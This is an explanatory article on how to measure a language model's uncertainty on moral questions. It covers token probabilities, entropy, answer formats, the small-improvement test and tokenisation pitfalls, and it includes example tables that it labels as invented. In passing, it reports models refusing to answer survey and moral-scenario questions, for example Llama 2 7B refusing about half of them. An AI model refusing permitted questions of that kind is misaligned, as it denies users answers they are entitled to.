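# Measuring a language model's uncertainty on moral questions

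## Moral uncertainty, indecision and what a model's output can show

A large language model is a program that continues text. When it answers a moral question, its tone is a poor guide to how settled the answer is, because the same model may give the opposite answer just as firmly on the next run. Measuring a model's moral uncertainty means finding out how its probability spreads over the possible verdicts, what confidence it reports, and how easily the verdict changes. The methods come mostly from machine learning, where researchers estimate how far to trust a model's output, and several of the concepts come from moral philosophy. These measurements matter in practice because people bring moral and personal conflicts to chatbots and normally see one answer, with no sign of the others the model might have given.

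MoralChoice is a survey of 1,367 moral scenarios that Scherrer, Shi and colleagues gave to 28 language models in *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs* (2023). In one scenario, a terminally ill mother in constant pain asks her child to help her die, and the model, answering as the child, must either refuse or assist. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026), which reuses the scenarios, describes this one as a dilemma in which both actions violate some moral rule. Yet four of the large commercial models of 2023 (GPT-4, two versions of Claude and Google's PaLM 2) each gave refusal an average probability of at least 75 percent across several wordings.

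An experimenter can take four readings of one model on this question. The figures here are invented.

| Reading | What the experimenter does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Answer-token probability | Labels refusal "A" and assistance "B", and reads the probability of each letter before the model writes anything | A 0.95, B 0.05 |
| Sampled verdict frequency | Runs the same prompt 20 times and counts verdicts | 19 refuse, 1 assists |
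| Stated confidence | Asks the model how confident it is, from 0 to 100 | 70 |
| Verdicts under rewording | Swaps the options, so that refusal is "B" | Refuse 0.65, assist 0.35 |

These results are consistent. The first two rows agree because, when the answer is a single letter drawn at its own probability, the share of runs giving that letter approaches that probability over many runs. The swap changes the text the model works from, so it can change the probabilities too. The stated confidence of 70 is itself generated text, and nothing in the way a model works forces it to match the probabilities. *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in LLaMA 3.1-8B-Instruct* (2026) gives a clear example with trolley problems, in which diverting a runaway trolley kills one person to save several. Some responses gave no verdict, including one that left the decision to individual moral perspectives, but still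 reported a confidence of 8. Responses with a definite verdict reported 8 or 9.

Token probabilities can also change while the verdict stays the same. *Beyond Sycophancy* (2026), a study of social influence on models across 78 dilemmas, therefore measures the probabilities at the answer position as well as the answer.

### How a model produces an answer

A model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a score z for every token in its vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

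pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Only the differences between scores affect the probabilities. If "A" scores 1.39 above "B" and every other token is negligible, "A" is four times as likely as "B", so the split is 80/20. Decoding settings, mainly the temperature, can sharpen or flatten these probabilities. The program then draws one token at random according to the resulting probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Two runs of the same prompt can therefore end in opposite verdicts even though nothing inside the model has changed.

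A model can express the same verdict in many ways, such as "A", "I would refuse" and "I couldn't bring myself to do it". Scherrer and colleagues therefore define the probability of an action as the sum of the probabilities of every token sequence that expresses it. The number of possible sequences grows exponentially with length, so nobody can list them all, and token probabilities are unavailable for many commercial models. The researchers instead estimated the probability by sampling responses, using rules to match each one to an action, and counting how often each action occurred.

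Training affects how widely a model spreads its probability across possible answers. Developers first train a model to predict the next token in a large body of human writing. Instruction tuning then trains it on examples of requests with suitable responses, and preference training rewards the responses that people rate highly. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, reports evidence that preference training can make output probabilities a worse guide to correctness. On moral questions, it may also narrow the spread. In MoralChoice, most models with firm preferences in ambiguous cases were commercial ones that had undergone safety and preference training, while open models tuned only on academic tasks remained uncertain. Scherrer and colleagues suspect that the training is responsible, but the two groups also differed in size and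 developer, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of training.

Many current models write out a chain of thought before they answer. The model samples this reasoning token by token, and the answer depends on it. Suppose half of all runs produce reasoning that leads to refusal and half produce reasoning that leads to assistance, and the letter that gives the answer has a probability of 0.99 each time. Anyone who measures only that probability will see near-certainty in a model that is evenly split. *How Does the Thinking Step Influence Model Safety?* (2026) treats sudden local drops in uncertainty during the reasoning as points where a decision becomes fixed. If that is right, much of the indecision is already resolved by the time the answer appears.

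### Entropy

The usual summary of a verdict distribution is its entropy:

H = −Σ p(v) log₂ p(v)

where the sum runs over the possible verdicts v. With two verdicts an even split gives 1 bit, 80/20 gives 0.72, 95/5 gives 0.29, and certainty gives 0. The curve is flat near the middle (60/40 still gives 0.97 bits), so entropy hardly separates a slight leaning from none. It is also blind to direction: a model that refuses 80 percent of the time and one that assists 80 percent of the time get the same score.

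The base of the logarithm causes confusion. When a model chooses between two options, a reported entropy of 0.7 can mean an even split if the logarithm is natural, or a split of roughly 80/20 if it is base 2. Scherrer and colleagues equate 0.7 with roughly 80/20, which fits only base 2.

Where there are more than two verdicts, researchers often divide the entropy by its largest possible value, log K for K verdicts, so that the scale runs from 0 to 1. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) did this with five verdicts on who was to blame in 200 personal conflicts from the Reddit forum r/AmItheAsshole, running each conflict fifteen times per model. An even split between two of the five verdicts scores only 0.43 on this scale, and a single dissenting verdict in fifteen scores 0.15. Average scores for the four models ranged from 0.043 for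 GPT-4.1 to 0.157 for DeepSeek V3, so even the least consistent model averaged about the same as one dissenting verdict in fifteen.

### Seven states behind an even split

At least seven different states could lead a model to split evenly between refusing and assisting, and the entropy is 1 bit in every case.

| State | In the mother's case | What should move the split |
|---|---|---|
| Divided belief among moral theories | One theory forbids helping anyone to die; another gives her own wish the last word | Telling the model to apply one theory |
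| Conflict between accepted values | Mercy and the rule against killing both count, and they pull apart | Removing one consideration, such as the pain |
| Indifference | The two acts come out equally good | Any small improvement to one option |
| Incomparability | Neither act is better, and they are not equal either | Only a large improvement |
| Missing facts | The prognosis, the law and her state of mind are unknown | Supplying the facts |
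| Misunderstanding | The model does not follow the question or the answer format | A plainer question |
| Bias toward an option label | The model favours "A" whatever "A" stands for | Swapping the labels |

The last column follows from the definitions, but an experimenter would still have to show that an edit changed only what it was meant to change.

Philosophers have written most about the first row. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, describe Alice, who has £20 and can spend it on a restaurant meal or on bed nets that would protect eight children from malaria for two years. Although she knows every relevant fact about what the money would do, she may not know whether she must give it away, because she doesn't know how strong her obligations to distant strangers are. They model her uncertainty as a set of credences, or degrees of belief, spread over rival moral theories.

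The theory of moral uncertainty gives no support for reading a verdict distribution as a picture of such credences, with 50/50 verdicts standing for 50/50 belief. MacAskill and colleagues argue that, where such comparisons make sense, a person should choose the option with the highest expected choiceworthiness, meaning the strength of the reasons for it, averaged over theories by credence. Suppose one theory favours assisting by 10 units, another favours refusing by 40, and belief is split evenly between them. Refusing wins by 15 units on average, so someone following this rule would refuse every time, and their verdicts would have zero entropy even though their belief is as divided as it could be. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* describes a rival rule, which is to follow whichever theory one believes most. Under that rule, a 51/49 division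 of belief also yields the same verdict every time. Low entropy therefore shows that the verdict is settled, but it is compatible with deep moral uncertainty.

*Moral Uncertainty* also separates certitude (how sure someone is), importance (how much is at stake morally) and robustness (how well a judgment survives new information). A person whose strong moral opinions change with each newspaper they read has high certitude and little robustness. Someone can also be sure that a reason is weak, or unsure about one that would matter a lot if it held. Measurements of a model correspond only loosely to these concepts. Its stated confidence resembles certitude, and the share of its verdicts that survive a change of prompt resembles robustness. Since certitude and robustness can differ, there is reason to expect these two measurements to diverge.

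Indecision in people also differs from random choice. In *Indecision Modeling*, McElfresh, Chan and colleagues (2020) asked participants who should receive a single donor kidney in 15 pairings of two patients. One group of 60 people had to pick a patient. Another group of 62 could also choose to flip a coin, and did so in 275 of 930 answers, or about 30 percent. If they had been indifferent when they chose the coin, dropping those answers, or counting each as half a vote for each patient, should have reproduced the forced group's results. Neither method did. The less popular patient got 17 percent of the votes in the forced group, compared with 11 percent in the second group when the coin flips were dropped and 23 percent when they were split. The study also models several causes of indecision: options too similar to separate, options that are both unattractive or both attractive, and options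 that each win on some attribute. A forced choice doesn't show which of these causes applies. Language models rarely chose a coin flip in the kidney dilemmas of *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025), however the option was worded, so a model's failure to use such an option is weak evidence that it has a settled view.

A different test can help tell indifference from incomparability, which is to improve one option slightly and see whether the chooser now prefers it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* explains it with Joseph Raz's example of two successful careers, one in law and one as a clarinettist, where neither seems better. If they were exactly equal, a slightly improved legal career would be better than the musical one, but to many people it does not seem better. In the mother's case, the improvement might be a slightly better hospice room if the child refuses.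 An indifferent chooser should then refuse, while one for whom the acts are incomparable should stay torn. Philosophers disagree about what it shows when a slight improvement doesn't settle the choice. Some see incomparability, some a fourth relation they call parity, and some only vagueness in the word "better". The test can therefore rule out indifference, but it can't show which of these explanations is right.

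When a question omits relevant facts, a model's uncertainty may be concentrated on the tokens related to them. *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (2026) reports that a model trained to abstain on mathematics problems with missing premises showed higher entropy on the tokens related to those premises. It is an open question whether the same would happen with a moral question that omits a patient's prognosis.

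The remaining two states have nothing to do with morality, but they can produce the same result as indecision. Shi and Scherrer (2024), in *Evaluating LLM Responses to Moral Scenarios*, mention a model that always picks whichever option comes first. Such a model looks certain in either order, but averaging the two orders gives an even split, or 1 bit of entropy, on every question in the survey. The analyst's rules can also produce an even split. When a model gave no valid answer to a scenario in a given format, the MoralChoice analysis entered 0.5 for that format, so a model that could not follow the instructions, or would not answer, was recorded there as evenly split.

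### Lack of knowledge and irreducible variation

Machine learning normally divides uncertainty into only two kinds. Yang and colleagues define epistemic uncertainty as uncertainty from lack of knowledge, which more data can reduce, and aleatoric uncertainty as uncertainty from randomness in the process that generates the data, which no further information can remove. Their example of aleatoric uncertainty is a fair coin, because no amount of training can get a prediction of heads above 50 percent.

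Alice's case fits neither category well. She has all the facts, so more data of the ordinary kind won't help her, but nothing about her problem is random, and reflection or a good argument might settle it. Incomparability fits even less well. The philosopher Derek Parfit held that some comparisons of value are imprecise in themselves, and that this imprecision is "part of what we would know if we knew the full facts" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). On that view, a perfectly informed judge would still find neither option better, and no chance process would be involved.

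People disagree about assisted suicide, so a model trained to predict human text will spread its probability over what different people would say. This spread reflects irreducible variation in the training data. It may simulate human disagreement and have no bearing on whether the model is responding to conflicting considerations.

### Validating a measure without an answer key

On factual questions, researchers can check a measure of uncertainty against the correct answers. Of a hundred answers that each get a probability of 80 percent, about eighty should be right. This match between probability and accuracy is called calibration. Researchers can't check it on moral questions because, as van Nuenen and Sachdeva put it, "correctness" is undefined in normative judgment. Even if there are moral truths, there is no agreed list of them to score against, so researchers need other evidence that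 a measure works.

A measure of moral uncertainty should give higher readings on cases that people find ambiguous. MoralChoice allows this comparison because three annotators judged each of its 687 low-ambiguity scenarios, and a majority had to agree that one action was clearly preferable. Most models were confident on those scenarios and uncertain on the 680 ambiguous ones, but the exceptions limit what the comparison can show. Several of the smallest models were uncertain even in cases such as whether to brake for a pedestrian. For the small OpenAI models, this was because their answers changed with option order and question format. Seven other models averaged about an 80/20 split between the two actions on the ambiguous scenarios. The measure could have failed there, but it could equally have shown correctly that these models have settled verdicts where people don't. The comparison is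 therefore useful for testing a measure on a whole set of questions, but not much help in checking its reading on any one of them.

A measure should also give about the same value when someone repeats it. Individual verdicts may vary from run to run, since entropy measures that variation, but the entropy estimate itself should be stable, and small samples make it unreliable. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) used six runs per scenario and found four models mostly consistent, with OpenAI's o3 the most variable. But a model with a true split of 80/20 will give six identical verdicts about 26 percent of the time, and its measured entropy is then zero. Repeatability is also not enough to validate a measure, since the model that always picks the first option gives repeatable results too. Its failure shows only when someone compares scenarios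 and sees that it scores the same on the pedestrian as on the dying mother.

The most demanding requirement is that the measure predict something it was not computed from, such as whether the verdict will change later. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva tested this by computing entropy from runs 2 to 15 of each conflict, then counting how often edited versions of the story produced a verdict different from run 1. If they had used the same runs for both, a single odd verdict would have raised both the entropy and the count of changes, inflating the correlation between them. The correlation ranged from 0.23 for GPT-4.1 to 0.49 for DeepSeek V3 across the four models. Depending on the model, the predicted chance of a changed verdict was between 15 and 25 percent at a normalised entropy of 0.05, and between 35 and 55 percent at 0.4.

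These correlations show real but modest predictive power. A correlation of 0.49 accounts for about a quarter of the variation between cases, and 0.23 for about a twentieth. Entropy may predict poorly for GPT-4.1 partly because it is so often close to zero that there is little variation to correlate. The pattern of changes is also what one would expect if moral ambiguity caused them. Verdicts that nobody was at fault changed 54 percent of the time, compared with 9 percent for verdicts that blamed only the other party. But a verdict close to the boundary between two labels changes easily whatever the cause, so a model that is uncertain only because of formatting would pass this test as well as one whose uncertainty comes from a conflict between mercy and the rule against killing.

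## Choosing the questions and the permitted answers

Researchers can test some of the non-moral explanations for a split by choosing which questions to ask and which answers to permit. A question set needs cases with an obvious verdict as well as hard ones. If a model may only reply "A" or "B", its replies cannot show whether it would otherwise have declined to choose.

### Clear, contested and incomplete cases

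Questions with a clear answer can serve as controls. *Who Gets the Kidney?* includes pairs of patients in which one has the stronger claim on every attribute. More than 90 percent of people typically agreed on these, and the models reliably picked the same patient, so they could evidently do the task. In other pairs the attributes conflicted, and earlier research had shown that people disagree about which patient to choose. Most models still consistently favoured one patient, often the one most people had not chosen. Human disagreement is therefore a reasonable guide to candidate questions, but it doesn't guarantee that a model will be undecided about them.

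Newer models are also less often undecided. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) reports that an older model, Llama-2-7B-Chat, often gave the rule-breaking action a probability between 0.25 and 0.75, while Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct and GPT-5.1 mostly gave it a probability close to 0 or 1. A set of dilemmas that produced a useful range of entropies in 2023 may now produce almost only entropies near zero. One remedy is to write several versions of each contested case that vary the strength of the reasons for acting, for instance by changing how many people the action would help, and to look for the point where the model's verdict changes.

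The two options should differ in their moral content and in as little else as possible. In *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias*, Won, Jang and Kim (2026) wrote 18 dilemmas in which no law, safety rule or contract settles the matter, the person in the story has the authority to decide, and the options are similar in length and framing. Giving the person that authority leaves the model no grounds to avoid the choice by replying that the decision belongs to someone else.

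Cases that lack a decisive fact work best in pairs, with one version that supplies the fact and one that omits it. *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (Hosseini, Khanna and Wang, 2026) built such pairs from questions about rankings, such as whether a person prefers one item to another given a partial list of their preferences. These questions aren't moral, but logic determines the right answer, even when that answer is that the information is insufficient. All four models did much worse on questions with insufficient information. Where the stated comparisons left two items unranked, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro tended to commit to an answer anyway. GPT-5.2 and the open-weight OSS-120B made the opposite error, stopping their search early and declaring items incomparable even when the comparisons implied a ranking. A test with only the incomplete questions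 would have made those two models look good at noticing missing information.

### Famous dilemmas

The trolley problem and similar well-known dilemmas are poor test cases because the training data contain the dilemmas and decades of argument about them. *Analyzing the Ethical Logic of Eight Large Language Models* (Neuman, Coleman and Shah, 2025) used five classics, including the Heinz dilemma, in which a man must decide whether to save his wife by stealing a drug he can't afford. The models readily recognised the famous cases and named the relevant philosophical traditions. Their answers often began with a statement that such dilemmas have no accepted solution, but the models usually chose an option when pressed. Both the hedge and the choice could reproduce what people have written about the case.

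An experimenter can test for this by keeping the structure of a famous dilemma and changing its setting. If the verdict distribution changes a lot, familiarity may be responsible, although a new setting can also introduce new moral considerations. Fresh material is hard to find. In *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?*, Choi, Yang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 write dilemmas from film synopses, so the wording is new but a model may already know the plots. The safest cases are ones the experimenter writes after the model's training cutoff and keeps offline until testing is over.

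### Forced and open answers

Each answer format makes some states visible and merges others.

| Format | What it can show | What it merges or hides |
|---|---|---|
| Two options | Which way the model leans when it must choose | Weak leanings, indifference and abstention all come out as a verdict |
| Scale | Strength as well as direction | The midpoint can mean balance, conflict or no view |
| "Neither" or "it depends" | Willingness to leave the question open | Indifference, missing facts and evasion |
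| Open advice | Conditions, compromises and refusals | Little, but someone must sort the answers into verdicts |

For several years most researchers used the first format. In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) reviewed studies that gave models the Political Compass Test, which has 62 propositions and four possible answers, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", with no neutral option. Ten of the twelve studies they found used prompts meant to make the model pick an answer. When they left out such instructions, four of the ten models they tested gave no valid answers, and the model that answered most often, a version of Mistral 7B, gave valid answers to only 76 percent of the propositions.

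They also read 100 of the invalid answers, all of which a forced choice would have turned into verdicts. In 95 the model emphasised that it couldn't hold opinions, but in 63 it argued for both sides and in 22 for one side. It refused to answer in only 6.

The team then asked GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B for open-ended writing, such as a blog post, with an instruction to take a clear stance. GPT-3.5 mostly agreed with 19 of the 62 propositions in multiple choice but mostly disagreed with them in open-ended writing. Mistral did the same on 23. Neither model switched from disagreeing to agreeing on any proposition. If the models had been undecided, some changes should have gone each way, so this pattern suggests a bias in at least one of the formats. Both models are long out of date and the rates won't carry over to current ones, but the comparison is still worth running on any new model.

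Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) later measured the effect of allowing neutral answers. In *Mind the Gap*, they asked 24 models to compare abstract values, such as truthfulness and privacy, and to choose between actions in concrete dilemmas. When models could answer "Equal Preference" or "Depends", between 48 and 100 percent of their answers about abstract values were neutral, depending on the model. The researchers then ranked the values by the remaining definite answers and compared this ranking with one from forced choices in the dilemmas. For Llama 3.1 405B, the correlation between the two rankings was about 0.7, up from about 0.2 when both tasks were forced. Many of the forced answers about abstract values evidently carried little information. When the dilemmas also allowed neutral answers, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many models, because too few definite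 choices remained to rank the values.

Whether truthfulness matters more than privacy depends on the case, so a model with a firm verdict on every concrete question can still sensibly answer "Depends" to the abstract one. The high neutral rates therefore don't mean that the models were undecided about half of all moral questions.

Open advice comes closest to how people use chatbots, and it lets the model recommend an action that the experimenter didn't list. Choi and colleagues tested the effect of such alternatives by adding two to each of 307 dilemmas: a compromise, and an option that changed the terms of the conflict. People chose one of the additions about 60 percent of the time, whether a person or GPT-5 had written them. The 15 models chose them 41 percent of the time when people had written them and 82 percent when GPT-5 had. The human-written and GPT-5-written additions belonged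 to different dilemmas, which may explain part of the models' shift, but people's steady rate suggests that authorship mattered too. It is therefore prudent for one author to write every option. A compromise should also count as a separate verdict, since a model that recommends one has given a definite answer.

### Neutral options and scales

How often models choose a neutral option varies widely between studies. In the kidney dilemmas they almost never did. A pilot for *Do Large Language Models Walk Their Talk?* (2025) offered selfish, balanced and generous responses to everyday situations. Every model chose the balanced response every time, so the researchers dropped that option. Neither result is strong evidence about how undecided the models were. "Balanced" can be a definite answer to a question about sharing money, and a model may choose a middle option because it was trained to be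 cautious.

Offering a separate option for each reason may not solve this. *Who Gets the Kidney?* replaced the coin flip with statements that both patients deserved the kidney, that neither did, that they were too similar, or "I need more information". The models still rarely chose any of them, although the wording affected the rate for Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash. A follow-up question is a stronger check. If a model answers "it depends", the experimenter can ask which fact it depends on and then supply that fact. A model that needed the fact should then reach a verdict, whereas an evasive one is likely to say the answer depends on something else.

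Offering a neutral option can cause a model to abstain. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) tests this on questions with known answers by adding "Unknown" to the choices, then removing it and rerunning the questions on which the model abstained. The same procedure is useful for moral questions. An even split across 20 forced reruns would fit indecision, whereas 19 matching answers would show that the model had a clear leaning despite abstaining. Clear cases should include the neutral option too, to show how often a model chooses it without cause. When Hosseini and colleagues offered "there is not enough information to decide", Gemini 2.5 Pro became better at spotting unanswerable questions, but Claude 4.5 Sonnet began to choose the option for answerable ones as well.

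Scales have the same problem at their midpoint. *Bias in the Mirror* (2024) lets models answer the Political Compass propositions on a scale from -10 to 10 and proposes adding nonsensical questions as a baseline. If a model also answers 0 to nonsensical questions, its 0 on euthanasia may just be its default answer.

### CLASH

In *CLASH*, a neutral answer can be correct, which is unusual for moral questions. Lee, Kwon and colleagues (2025) collected 345 long dilemmas from public websites, covering medicine, business, journalism and government, and wrote 11 descriptions of a "Character A" for each, making 3,795 perspectives. They asked whether the character would find a given action acceptable and allowed the answers "Yes", "No" and "Ambiguous". In one dilemma, the character must either debit a customer's account without consent or let a colleague lose her job.

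The description determines the right answer. If the character endorses both values equally, the answer is "Ambiguous". If the character is drawn to both but ranks one higher, it is "Yes" or "No". Three annotators who didn't know the intended answers agreed almost perfectly. The models did much worse on the balanced cases.

| Model | Correct when both values are equal (%) | Correct when one value comes first (%) |
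|---|---|---|
| Mistral-123B | 62.9 | 85.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51.6 | 54.1 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 51.0 | 95.2 |
| GPT-5 | 24.1 | 95.4 |
| DeepSeek 3.1 | 12.5 | 97.0 |

Random guessing would score about 33 percent, so GPT-5 and DeepSeek were systematically avoiding "Ambiguous". Llama and Claude score about the same on the balanced cases, and only the second column shows that Claude distinguished the two kinds of character much better. The wording of the ambivalence also mattered. GPT-5 got 59.9 percent right when the character first favoured one value and then came to hold both equally.

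Lee and colleagues found that when a model's final answer was wrong, its reasoning had more often settled on one side early and stayed there. In the bank case, Qwen3-32B wrote that the character might see the debit as a necessary evil, then answered "No".

CLASH tests whether a model understands someone else's ambivalence, and a model could describe Character A correctly while having a firm verdict of its own. It also collects only one answer per question, with the randomness turned off, so it yields no distribution of verdicts. Here it is mainly useful as a preliminary check. If a model can't use "Ambiguous" correctly for a character whose values are spelled out, an experimenter can infer very little from its failure to use the label in its own case.

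### The small-improvement test

Raz's example of the lawyer and the clarinettist illustrated the test of slightly improving one option. If the two options were equally good, the improvement should settle the choice. Chang (2013), in *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)*, points out that comparisons of value always hold in some respect. Two careers may be comparable in financial security but not in well-being. The prompt must therefore state the respect in which the options are compared, such as what someone morally ought to do, and keep it the same throughout.

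Suppose a charity can afford either a year of counselling for 40 teenagers or repairs to a neglected burial ground, which it promised the families it would make. An experimenter asks four models which it ought to do, running each comparison 200 times with each option listed first in half the runs. The table gives invented results, as the percentage of runs in which each model chose the first project named in the row.

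| Comparison | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counselling for 40 or the burial ground | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Counselling for 42 or the burial ground | 90 | 53 | 52 | 50 |
| Counselling for 38 or the burial ground | 11 | 48 | 49 | 50 |
| Counselling for 400 or the burial ground | 99 | 94 | 93 | 50 |
| Counselling for 42 or counselling for 40 | 98 | 97 | 55 | 50 |

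For Model 1 the projects are nearly equal, since adding or removing two teenagers changes its choice. Model 2 chooses 42 teenagers over 40 when it compares them directly, but the extra two barely affect its choice against the burial ground, which is the pattern to expect from incomparable options. Model 3's results match Model 2's except in the last row, which shows that a difference of two has little effect on its choice even in a direct comparison. That row is needed to distinguish incomparability from insensitivity to small differences.

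Model 4's even split comes entirely from label bias, since it gives the same letter every time. Claude Opus 4.8 did the same on one of Won and colleagues' dilemmas, answering "B" in all 20 runs with the options in one order and in all 20 with them reversed. It favoured the same letter in both orders on 61 percent of the dilemmas when they ran it through a subscription command-line client, and on 22 percent when they used a configuration with reasoning enabled. Reporting the two orders separately reveals this bias, because a model that is evenly split between the options themselves should choose each about 50 percent of the time in both orders.

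A split counts as persistent when the test finds no change, so the test needs enough runs to detect a change. With 200 runs per row, the 95 percent margin on the difference between two shares near one half is about 10 percentage points, so Model 2's move from 50 to 53 percent could easily be chance. With 20 runs per row, the margin would be about 31 points, and the test could miss a substantial shift.

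Model 2's results also have explanations other than incomparability. Chang notes that one option may be better even when it is hard to know which, and a chooser who doesn't know might not respond to a small improvement either. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, argue that a model's inconsistent choices can come from a mixture of orderings that are each consistent. Suppose half the runs ranked promises first and half ranked the living first. Adding two more teenagers would then change nothing, even though each run had a clear preference. If those priorities were absolute, even 400 teenagers would leave the split at 50 percent, which is one way to tell this case from Model 2.

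The test also needs an even split to start from, and a model may never produce one. When Hosseini and colleagues asked about two bundles of items that a person's stated preferences left unranked, all four models almost always ranked them anyway, by comparing the best item in each. They did so even when one bundle held 20 items and the other held one, and they seldom mentioned making an assumption. A model that settles moral conflicts by a similar unstated rule would give the same verdict on every run, so its verdict distribution would match that of a model for which one option was clearly better.

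## Reading the probabilities of the answer tokens

In the charity example, each row took 200 runs and still had a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. When a model's token probabilities are available, an experimenter can read the split from a single pass, with no sampling error. The probabilities are for one position in the text, so they are useful only if the model is about to give its verdict there.

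### The procedure

1. Write the question with two labelled options and an instruction to answer with the label alone.
2. Write the first words of the model's reply, such as "My answer is option", so that the next token should be a label. Researchers call this prefilling.
3. Run the model once and read the scores of the tokens at that position.
4. Turn the scores into probabilities, and add together the tokens that name the same option.
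5. Add up the probabilities of all the options. This total is the option mass.
6. If the option mass is high enough, divide each option's probability by it and compute the entropy.
7. Repeat with the options swapped, in case the model favours a label or a position.

Suppose that in the dying mother's case "A" (refuse) gets a score of 14.2 and "B" (assist) gets 13.0. The difference is 1.2, so "A" is e^1.2 = 3.32 times as likely as "B". That makes the split 0.77 to 0.23, with an entropy of 0.78 bits. The option mass also depends on the other tokens' scores. If softmax over all the tokens gives "A" 0.70 and "B" 0.21, the option mass is 0.91, and the other 0.09 belongs to tokens that name neither option.

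Many providers return log-probabilities (the natural logarithms of the probabilities) instead of raw scores. In this example they would be -0.36 and -1.56. *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models* (2025) reads ratings from 0 to 5 on a moral questionnaire in this way. It notes that log-probabilities give the same distribution as raw scores, because the two differ only by a constant that cancels.

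The option mass is easy to forget because the final result looks normal without it. If both log-probabilities were 9 lower, the two options together would hold about 0.01 percent of the probability. The model would almost certainly write something else next, but the calculation would still return probabilities of 0.77 and 0.23 and an entropy of 0.78 bits.

### One label, several tokens

"A" and " A", with a space in front, are different tokens. If a prompt ends in "Answer:", an experimenter can add a space to the prompt and read the probability of "A", or leave the prompt alone and read the probability of " A". *Mind the Gap: A Closer Look at Tokenization for Multiple-Choice Question Answering with LLMs* (Sanz-Guerrero, Bui and von der Wense, 2025) compared the two methods on 15 models. On MMLU, a test of knowledge in 57 subjects, reading the letter with its space gave higher accuracy for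 every model, and the choice of method changed which model ranked first. On another test, the difference for one model was more than 11 percentage points.

Tokenising the answer letter together with its space also affected calibration. For Gemma 3 4B, it reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 7.4 to 1.7 points. With numbers as labels, Llama 3.1 8B gave identical results either way, because its tokeniser always splits the space from the digit. A formatting choice that changes probabilities this much will change entropies on moral questions too, so it is sensible to read the letter with its space and report that choice.

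The options must also begin with different tokens. "Case 1" and "Case 2" both start with "Case", so the first token can't separate them unless the experimenter prefills that word. *Scoring the Wrong Question* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives a less obvious example from a widely used prompt for rating summaries. Adding a space before each of the five ratings raised their option mass on Qwen3-4B from almost nothing to 0.99. But all five ratings then began with the same space token, so the reading couldn't distinguish a 1 from a 5.

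### First tokens and written answers

Until about 2024, most researchers read the probabilities of the reply's first token without prefilling anything. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) tested this method in *My Answer is C*. They gave six open models 414 survey questions on public issues, with the options in ten different orders, and compared the most probable label with the option chosen in the full reply. The two disagreed 66.2 percent of the time for the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 and 13.3 percent of the time for the 70-billion-parameter version.

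Refusals caused much of the disagreement. Llama 2 7B refused about half of the survey questions and every question in the "moral scenarios" part of MMLU, but its label probabilities could still be read as answers to all of them. Sample answers in the prompt also caused disagreement. When the instructions included the sample answer "C", the first-token reading for Llama 2 70B was "C" about 85 percent of the time, while its written answers were spread more evenly.

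In *Look at the Text* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2024), the mismatch between first-token and written answers on MMLU ranged from 10.2 percent for Mistral 7B to 56.8 percent for Gemma 7B. Gemma usually began by repeating the word "Answer:", and Llama 2 always began with a space. Reading a later token instead helped only slightly. The researchers also shuffled the options repeatedly and measured the entropy of the resulting answers. Gemma's entropy was 0.87 bits with first tokens and 0.56 with written answers, while Mistral's was 0.52 with both. Gemma would therefore have seemed much less consistent from its first tokens than it was in its written answers.

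Some disagreement is unavoidable when a program samples the written answer. If a model assigns refusal a probability of 0.77, 23 percent of sampled replies will give the opposite verdict. *Agree to Disagree?* (2025), a study of misgendering by language models, formally derives this kind of minimum disagreement and shows that it depends on how dominant the most probable token is. Sampling can't explain the rates from 2024, because both teams had the models pick the most probable token at every step.

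Newer models have the same problem. Cappelletti, Poppi and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling*, found that the most probable first token of Llama 3.1 8B was a valid label on only 9.5 percent of MMLU questions. Prefilling the response with a short phrase ending in "my answer is:" raised this to 99.3 percent. For Phi-4, it raised the share only from 10.7 to 41.2 percent. A first token that matches a label also may not be the model's answer, since "A" could be the start of "A possible answer could be C".

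Prefilling can change the model's verdict as well as the format of its answer. Cappelletti and colleagues tested eight models on Moral Stories, a set of questions about moral decisions in everyday situations. Seven of the models agreed with the answer key more often after prefilling, but Gemma 7B's agreement fell from 77.5 to 64.3 percent. It is therefore worth comparing the prefilled answers with full answers that the model writes to a sample of the questions.

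A high probability on the first token may reflect only a habit of phrasing. *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026) reports that the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 4 31B gave its most likely first token a probability of 0.995 on a set of school mathematics problems. When the researchers forced the model to start with one of the alternatives, it answered correctly about as often. The entropy of that first token would therefore measure how predictably the model begins a reply, not how uncertain it is about the answer.

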